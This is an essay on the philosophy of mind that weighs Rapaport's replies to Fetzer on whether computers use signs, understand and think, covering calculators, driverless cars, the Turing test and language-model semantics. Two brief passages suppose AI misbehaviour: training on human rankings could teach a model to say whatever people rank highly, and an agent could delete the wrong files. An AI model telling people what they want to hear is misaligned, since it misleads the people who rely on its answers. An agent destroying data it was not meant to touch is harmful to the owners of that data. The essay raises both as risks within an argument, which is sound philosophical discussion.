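48 = 2 × 18 + 12
18 = 1 × 12 + 6
12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 6, is the greatest common divisor. A calculator that follows these steps carries out a process that mediates between input and output, so under Incardona's premises it is a semiotic system. Yet Fetzer uses the pocket calculator as his example of a device whose symbols mean something only to its user, and Rapaport agrees that a calculator does not understand greatest common divisors.

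Rapaport could accept that calculators use signs in a minimal way. That would block Fetzer's argument that computers have no minds because they use no signs. But if a calculator is a semiotic system, then a semiotic system can fall far short of having a mind.

### What the calculator lacks

Rapaport's explanation is that the calculator's procedure isn't connected to anything else. In 1998 he described a program that computes greatest common divisors, has a store of information about arithmetic and can converse in English. Such a program could say, if asked what it was doing with 48 and 18, that it was looking for the largest whole number that divides both. It could explain that it can replace 48 with 12 because any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide 48 minus two 18s. It could use the answer to reduce 18/48 to 3/8, or to work out that 48 apples and 18 pears will fill at most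 six identical bags with no fruit left over. Rapaport says that it would understand greatest common divisors as well as a student who gave the same answers, and perhaps better than a student who couldn't explain the method.

Teachers judge understanding in much the same way. If they suspect that a student has only memorised the steps, they ask for a reason or set a problem in an unfamiliar form. Critics can reply that every further answer from a computer is just more marks. In *People Are Not Machines*, a sympathetic review of a book by Fetzer, Setzer (2001) argues that computers don't even add. Nobody knows how people work out 2 + 3, he says, so if what people do is addition, computers only combine numerals to give the expected result. But not knowing how people add is no evidence that computers do something else, and two very different methods can both be addition.

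Rapaport takes his second argument from another former student, Albert Goldfain. It addresses the more serious worry that whatever meaning the marks have comes from the users. Goldfain considers a computer that learns to count things it perceives. Each time it needs another number, it generates a new, arbitrary mark, so the first three might be b4532, b182 and b9000. Psychologists call such private tags *numerons* and the public counting words of a language *numerlogs*. Goldfain's dissertation, as Rapaport reports it, shows in detail how a computer could do mathematics using only its numerons. Someone who found b182 in the computer's memory, without knowing the order of the marks, would not know that it served as "2". The computer can later associate b182 with "2", and people can then check its sums. Goldfain concludes that, for the computer, the marks stand for numbers.

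This is a good answer to the claim that users supply the meaning, because at first no user knows what b182 means. If it means anything, its meaning comes from its place in the computer's own sequence and the history of counting behind it. A sceptic can still say that it doesn't mean anything to anyone. The mileage counter in an old car also steps through an ordered series of states as the wheels turn, and few people would say that the position of a cog represents a number to the counter. Goldfain's computer does far more, since it can count many kinds of things and calculate with the results, but the argument doesn't establish how much more is enough. Numbers are also an easier case than hamburgers, as they are for the symbol grounding problem.

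### The red light

The third argument concerns a red traffic light, which Fetzer wrote stands for braking and coming to a halt "for those who know 'the rules of the road'". He thought a computer could not use the light in this way. Rapaport agrees that storing the rules is not enough. Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could retrieve and reason about stored information, but he says no one would claim the information meant anything to Watson. A computer must also use the rules to drive. He pointed to the driverless vehicles that had completed contests run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Driverless taxis now stop at red lights on ordinary city streets.

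Whether this is enough depends on what "for the system itself" requires. Fetzer proposed a test, quoted by Konderak, in which something is a sign for a system if it can affect the system's behaviour and if the fact that it stands for something makes a difference to that behaviour. A sensor wired to a car's brakes would meet only the first condition, because the car would stop for any red light, including one in a shop window. A more capable car might distinguish the signal for its own lane from the signal for the next one, brake earlier on a wet road and drive on if a police officer waves it through. That car seems to pass both parts of the test, because its behaviour depends on what the light stands for and not just on its colour.

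In another version, Fetzer says the signal must affect the system's behaviour because it stands for something *for the system*. This is circular, because the test was meant to explain that phrase. Konderak suggests looking at changes in the system's internal structure as well as its behaviour, and argues that agents built with SNePS pass this test. SNePS is the network program in which Rapaport modelled Helen Keller's discovery. Suppose one of these agents has learned that Russia is a big country and then reads about "the country that the novel *War and Peace* is about". If it has also learned that the novel is about Russia, it adds what it reads to its existing node for Russia. If not, it creates a new node. The agent's interpretation of the phrase therefore depends on what it has learned, and no programmer has to choose it.

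Konderak also answers Fetzer's claim that the grounding side of the triangle is missing. He considers a scientist who makes an exact physical copy of a person. He says the copy's words would refer to nothing at first, because the copy has had no dealings with the world, but would come to refer after it had spent some time among real things. If a history of interaction can give the copy's words reference, it is hard to see why it couldn't do the same for the symbols of a computer, even if the first ones came from a programmer.

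These answers to Fetzer are good, but they don't fit well with internalism, Rapaport's principle that a thinker has direct access only to its own representations. If a red light stands for stopping because the vehicle uses it on the road, then the road helps to fix the meaning. Rapaport replies that the vehicle has to store its sensory input internally before it can compute with it. True, but Watson had internal representations too, and Rapaport said that what Watson lacked was use. Gregoromichelaki (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, concludes from the symbol grounding problem and recent progress in AI that researchers should stop thinking of agents as manipulators of inner symbols and instead study how agents and their surroundings interact. One can stop short of that conclusion and still think that the argument about the red light works better without internalism.

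Fetzer seems not to have published a reply to the 2012 paper. The online bibliography dblp lists nothing by him in the volume where it appeared (*International Journal of Signs and Semiotic Systems, Volume 2*, 2012). An earlier paper, *Thinking and computing*, suggests how he might have replied. In it, Fetzer (1997) argues that computers cannot even compute without their human users, because they solve problems only under the users' interpretation. On that view, engineers interpret some state of the car as recognising a signal, and the car itself recognises nothing. This resembles Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer, and it has the same weakness, since the car would stop at the light with nobody in it and nobody watching, and would have driven on if the light had been green.

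In another sense, a red light might mean something to a driver and nothing to a car because the driver doesn't want to die, whereas nothing matters to the car. People can use signs without having a personal stake, as when someone sees smoke on a distant hill as a sign of fire but has no interest in the fire. But Fetzer might say that a creature to which nothing ever mattered could not use signs.

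### Attitudes and personal history

Fetzer makes a similar point in his "affective" argument. He defines a word's denotation for a person as the things it applies to that the person has encountered, and its connotation as the person's attitudes and emotions in response to them. Together they make up what the word means for that person. "Dog" therefore means one thing to somebody who grew up with a spaniel and another to somebody who was bitten by one at the age of five. In the *Minds and Machines* paper that Rapaport was answering, Fetzer (2011) similarly says that how signs affect behaviour depends on existing motives, beliefs, ethics and abilities.

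From this he argues that minds are not computers. Emotions, attitudes and personal histories affect how one thought leads to another, but they do not affect algorithms, and computers run on algorithms. So the processes that control thinking must be fundamentally different from those that control computers.

The claim about algorithms is ambiguous. A machine's instructions may stay the same whatever has happened to it, but its results also depend on its data, which can include a record of the past. Two spam filters that start with identical code can treat the same message differently after a year of learning from different people's mail.

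Rapaport's own example is a program that he and Karen Ehrlich developed with students and colleagues. It works out a meaning for an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and the reader's existing beliefs, a process they call contextual vocabulary acquisition. Rapaport argues that the text alone cannot supply the meaning, contrary to what some reading teachers had held. Given the sentence "The lurcher slept by the fire," a reader who associates firesides with pets may guess that a lurcher is a dog, while one who associates them with parties may guess that it is a drunken guest. The program will likewise arrive at different meanings if it has different beliefs. Rapaport says that a reader's beliefs can include idiosyncratic attitudes, emotions and history.

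This refutes the claim that histories cannot affect what a computer does. It is less convincing about emotions. A program can store the belief that dogs are frightening and use it to conclude that lurchers are probably frightening too, without being afraid. Rapaport also cites computational theories by Herbert Simon, Aaron Sloman, Rosalind Picard and others, which he takes to show that emotions can affect the computers that model them. Such models count against Fetzer's premise as he states it, but he could restrict it to emotions that someone actually feels. Rapaport would then have to show either that a program could have feelings or that understanding a word doesn't require them. The second seems true for most words, since a vet who no longer feels much about dogs still knows what "dog" means.

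## Whether a machine that acts as if it thinks is thinking

Suppose a program used the word "dog" as well as the vet does. Fetzer would still say that it was only simulating someone who understood the word. In his 2012 paper, Rapaport sets out Fetzer's argument roughly as follows:

1. Programmers can go on improving computers so that they simulate people better and better.
2. A computer's performance may come closer and closer to a human being's without turning the computer into a thinking thing.
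3. The static, dynamic and affective differences between computers and people prevent computers from being thinking things.
4. So computers are not thinking things, however well they simulate people.

The third premise sums up Fetzer's arguments from signs, dreams and emotions, and the argument depends almost entirely on it. Without it, the second premise shows only that a machine could perform like a person without thinking. That is a reasonable warning against judging by performance alone, but it doesn't show that no such machine would think.

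In Fetzer's usage, one system *simulates* another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It *replicates* the other if it also uses the same or similar processes, and *emulates* it if it is also made of the same kind of stuff. A calculator that looked up every answer in a stored list would simulate a pupil doing long division. A calculator that followed the steps of long division would replicate the pupil, but only another human being could emulate her.

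Rapaport finds these distinctions useful but loose, since Fetzer doesn't specify how similar the processes must be. He adds that computer scientists tend to use "emulation" for a machine that follows the same algorithm, whatever its material. No ordinary computer can emulate a person in Fetzer's sense. That would count against machine thought only if the material mattered, and Fetzer's own definition of a sign user allows for artificial sign users.

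### Hurricanes and sums

Rapaport agrees that simulating a process is not always the same as carrying it out. A simulated hurricane does not get anyone outside the simulation wet, although it might wet a simulated person inside it, in whatever sense a simulated person can get wet.

In other cases the simulation is the real thing. A digital photograph is a picture. A program that simulates adding 2 and 3 really does add them and get 5. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, adds that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. He thinks cognition belongs with these cases because it is also information processing, so he concludes that a computer simulation of cognition is cognition.

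Rapaport's examples can't establish this, because his critics deny that cognition is like a sum. He quotes the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, who wrote that simulating the relevant computations would give a working replica of the mind "if the mind is a computational entity". Rapaport's thesis doesn't establish that condition, because it could be true even if human minds don't compute.

In 2012 Rapaport called something computable if an algorithm gives the right outputs *or* produces the behaviour in question, a definition that hides the difference between the two. An algorithm that gives the right sums is adding, but one that correctly predicts a hurricane's path doesn't produce a hurricane. If "cognition is computable" means that an algorithm could match the brain's inputs and outputs, then the successes of AI are good evidence for it, but it doesn't follow that a machine running the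 algorithm thinks. If it means that running the algorithm would produce thinking, then it does follow that the machine thinks, but Fetzer and Searle deny that running an algorithm would produce thinking.

The gap between a machine's acting as if it thinks and its thinking is wider if the brain doesn't compute. A programmer would then have no brain algorithm to copy, and the machine may have nothing in common with a person except its outputs. If the brain does compute, a programmer might copy its algorithm. The machine would then replicate human thinking in Fetzer's sense, and anyone who denied that it thought would have to explain why the material it was made of mattered.

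Producing the same outputs as a thinker doesn't seem to be enough for thinking. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. The lookup is an algorithm that gives the right outputs, but few people would say that the machine thinks about its replies.

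Rapaport could exclude Blockhead by requiring the program to do the kinds of work that cognition involves, such as drawing conclusions and changing its beliefs, though not necessarily in the way the brain does. The implementational implication is then plausible for reasoning and chess, where nothing seems to be missing once suitable steps have led to the right result, but much less plausible for pain. Rapaport has become more careful on this point. In 2012 he counted consciousness as part of cognition, but in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) he treats phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, as a possible exception.

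### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Other critics deny that any algorithm could match the brain's performance. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Rapaport's university, argue that the brain is a complex system in a technical sense, meaning that averaging its behaviour over space and time loses information that matters, and that what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. They hold that only a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system could equal human intelligence, and that an emulation requires a predictive model. Since they think no mathematical model can predict a complex system of this kind, they conclude that artificial general intelligence, a single system with the full range of human abilities, is impossible.

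Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Even if there is no known method of modelling complex systems, it doesn't follow that there could never be one. Turing proved that it is logically impossible to write a program that decides, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and at one point they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to claim that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come.

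He also denies that AI needs a perfect model of the brain. People manage with incomplete models of a complex world, and a machine would only have to perform within the range of human ability, without duplicating any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith themselves count steam engines as complex systems, and engineers build those without predicting exactly how the steam will move.

This is a good answer to a claim of impossibility, though it gives no positive reason to expect success. Language models count against one of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. These models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they make mistakes, as people do.

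### Language models take the Turing test

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Some critics infer that the model only predicts words. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy", because the task a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what the system does. Rapaport makes a similar point about himself, saying that he is firing neurons but also writing an essay.

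In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the vague question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with 284 participants, who were either undergraduates or volunteers from an online panel. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

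If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the program as the human about half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, the scores fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 21% without a persona, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

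GPT-4.5 was presumably just as intelligent without its persona, so the test partly measures acting. The result still isn't trivial, because no instruction would have got ELIZA to 73%.

Rapaport thinks the result of any such test depends heavily on the judge. His *credulous* judge is an ordinary person having a friendly conversation, who cannot tell the program from a human or isn't trying to. His *incredulous* judge is an expert who probes for particular features of intelligence. He says language models have passed with credulous judges but not, in general, with incredulous ones. Jones and Bergen's judges fall between the two, because they knew one of their partners was a machine but had only five minutes to find out which.

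Rapaport also suggests that intelligence depends partly on the judge's response. He compares this to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. He describes a user who played Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. Near the end, the program happened to repeat an earlier remark, which in its new context gave the user a new idea about the play. Rapaport says we learn more from this about the user than about ELIZA.

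The idea that intelligence is a matter of how judges respond to a machine's output fits poorly with the implementational implication. According to that implication, a machine that carries out the cognitive computations thinks, however anyone judges it. If intelligence were only a matter of response, a machine could lose it when the judge changed. Rapaport probably means that judges can only go by their responses to output. He does say that intelligence may have necessary features, just as food in a contest must at least be edible.

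Rapaport admits that educated opinion is divided. In a *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports disagreed with one another at once under its post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One replied that LLMs had been that intelligent for more than two years, and the next wrote "No, of course not."

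### Eighteen requirements

Rapaport lists 18 things for skeptical judges to look for when deciding whether a system thinks. A system need not have all of them, or have any of them to the highest degree.

| | Requirement | Rapaport's verdict on language models, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handle connected text, not just single sentences | Yes, but perhaps not the structure of sentences |
| 2 | Cope with bad grammar and recover from misunderstandings | Partly |
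| 3 | Ask questions, including about itself | Some do, perhaps without curiosity |
| 4 | Understand users' plans | Partly |
| 5 | Make plans of its own | No evidence |
| 6 | Act without prompting | Not yet |
| 7 | Make decisions in pursuit of goals | None given |
| 8 | Draw inferences and revise beliefs | Only seem to |
| 9 | Remember what it has heard, said and believed | Unclear; some may recall past conversations |
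| 10 | Be aware of what it is saying | No |
| 11 | Care about truth | No |
| 12 | Share attention with users and model their beliefs | No evidence |
| 13 | Learn from experience | Disputed |
| 14 | Have and use a model of the world | No explicit model |
| 15 | Learn new things about the world and language | No, only statistical patterns |
| 16 | Belong to a social setting | Not yet |
| 17 | Understand causes and uncertainty | None given |
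| 18 | Notice and overcome its own biases | Difficult, as it is for people |

Rapaport offered these as research goals. He warned that models were improving so quickly that some of his verdicts might already be wrong, and several do look too harsh.

In January he called models "reactive only". OpenAI's agents are models that can use software to work through a task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It is hard to see how a system could do that without planning. But people gave the agents these tasks, so the figures are not evidence of initiative.

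Rapaport also suspected that models treat a sentence as a string of words and miss its structure. Millière and Buckner describe experiments that provide evidence against this. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Models trained only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other can still make the two agree when many words separate them. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, the model got worse at agreement, so it had been using that information.

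Whether language models have a model of the world depends partly on what counts as one. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts any broad network of concepts linked by recognisable relations, such as dogs being animals. Søgaard argues that a system needs such a network to draw inferences it hasn't memorised. Rapaport allows that language models may form something of the kind but doubts that they use it. If Søgaard is right, they use it when they draw inferences they haven't memorised.

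He also wrote that models could infer a falsehood as easily as a truth, because they had no reasoning module. That is hard to believe, since Millière and Buckner report that such systems have matched or beaten people on tests of advanced mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. They also warn in the same survey that a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons, for instance because its training data included similar questions.

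Even right answers reached for the right reasons wouldn't show that a model cares about truth. Developers train models to be honest by having people rank their responses, but this could teach a model to say whatever people rank highly.

Some of Rapaport's other doubts are harder to test. He grants that models ask questions and seem to change their minds, but he wonders whether "real curiosity" prompts the questions and objects that models have no module for revising beliefs. These doubts resemble Fetzer's complaint about computers in general, and they conflict with Rapaport's own claims that simulated reasoning is reasoning and that how a system passes the test is irrelevant to the judge. He would do better to ask what curiosity or an intention does. For example, an intention normally lasts while someone carries out a plan and ends when the goal can't be reached. Researchers could look for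 states like that in a model without first deciding whether to call them real.

### Why he denies that they understand

Rapaport is cautious about language models even though he holds that relations among marks inside a system can amount to meaning, and these models have many such relations. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) explains that only some relations are enough. Language models have "distributional" semantics, which relies on the fact that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, as "cat" and "dog" both occur near "vet". He says they lack a full conceptual-role semantics, in which a word gets its meaning from its place in a whole network of concepts. He says they also lack internal representatives of things. On his theory, someone who understands "hamburger" has an internal representative of hamburgers to link to the word, but a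 model trained only on text can link it only to other words.

Rapaport regards this as a practical limitation, since developers can also train a model on images, sounds and sensor readings. The leading models now take images as well as text, so by his test they have begun to acquire what they lacked.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system could learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages without seeing what the messages are about. Rapaport objects that people learn new words from text. But they rely on words they already understand, and the octopus understands none. He replies more convincingly that the octopus might learn what the people meant if it could also see what they were talking about.

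Søgaard places Rapaport among those who think that language models have inferential but not referential meaning. On that view, a model can grasp that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, but its words don't refer to cars. This description fits Rapaport only roughly. Søgaard bases it on a 2002 paper about language processing in general. In 2025 Rapaport granted text-only models less than this, denying them a full conceptual-role semantics, but he thought models with other kinds of input could have more.

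Søgaard argues that language models have both kinds of meaning. A model represents words as points in a space with many dimensions. Models of different languages arrange these points so similarly that researchers can lay one arrangement over another and match "dog" with the German "Hund" without a dictionary. Researchers have found similar matches between models of text and models of images. Søgaard concludes that language models have at least "weak" reference, a relation between words and some other representation of the world.

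Rapaport's theory requires that sort of relation, so if Søgaard is right, Rapaport should credit text-only models with more than he does. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. Two maps of a town may match well enough for someone to lay one over the other, but neither contains the other. Similarly, a text model has no images until somebody connects it to an image model, even if the two models' points would line up.

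A stored image presumably represents a dog because a dog caused it. This is hard to reconcile with Rapaport's claim that a computer deluded about its connection to the world would be no worse off. If he keeps that claim, it is unclear why a rich enough structure learned from text couldn't serve as well as one learned from cameras. If he gives it up, he has a good reason to deny that the octopus understands, but that reason is about the octopus's history, not the relations among its marks.

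### Misplaced trust

Rapaport thinks that how people treat language models matters more than whether the models are really intelligent. People tend to treat anything that talks as if it were a person, so when a model uses language well, they trust its factual claims too. This is already happening, so he considers it a more pressing danger than the ones many commentators worry about, artificial general intelligence or the "Singularity", when machines would overtake human intelligence.

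Rapaport once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier. The AI-written summary at the top described an American actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he checked and found two men with that name. He accepts that such summaries may eventually deserve trust, as he thinks Wikipedia largely does now, but for now he advises readers to err on the side of incredulity, and to be sceptical of what people write too.

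This is sensible advice for anyone reading a model's answers. It is less adequate for agents that act, because an agent with access to a company's computers can delete the wrong files even if nobody believes what it writes. Credulity would still play a part, since someone has to trust the agent with the files.
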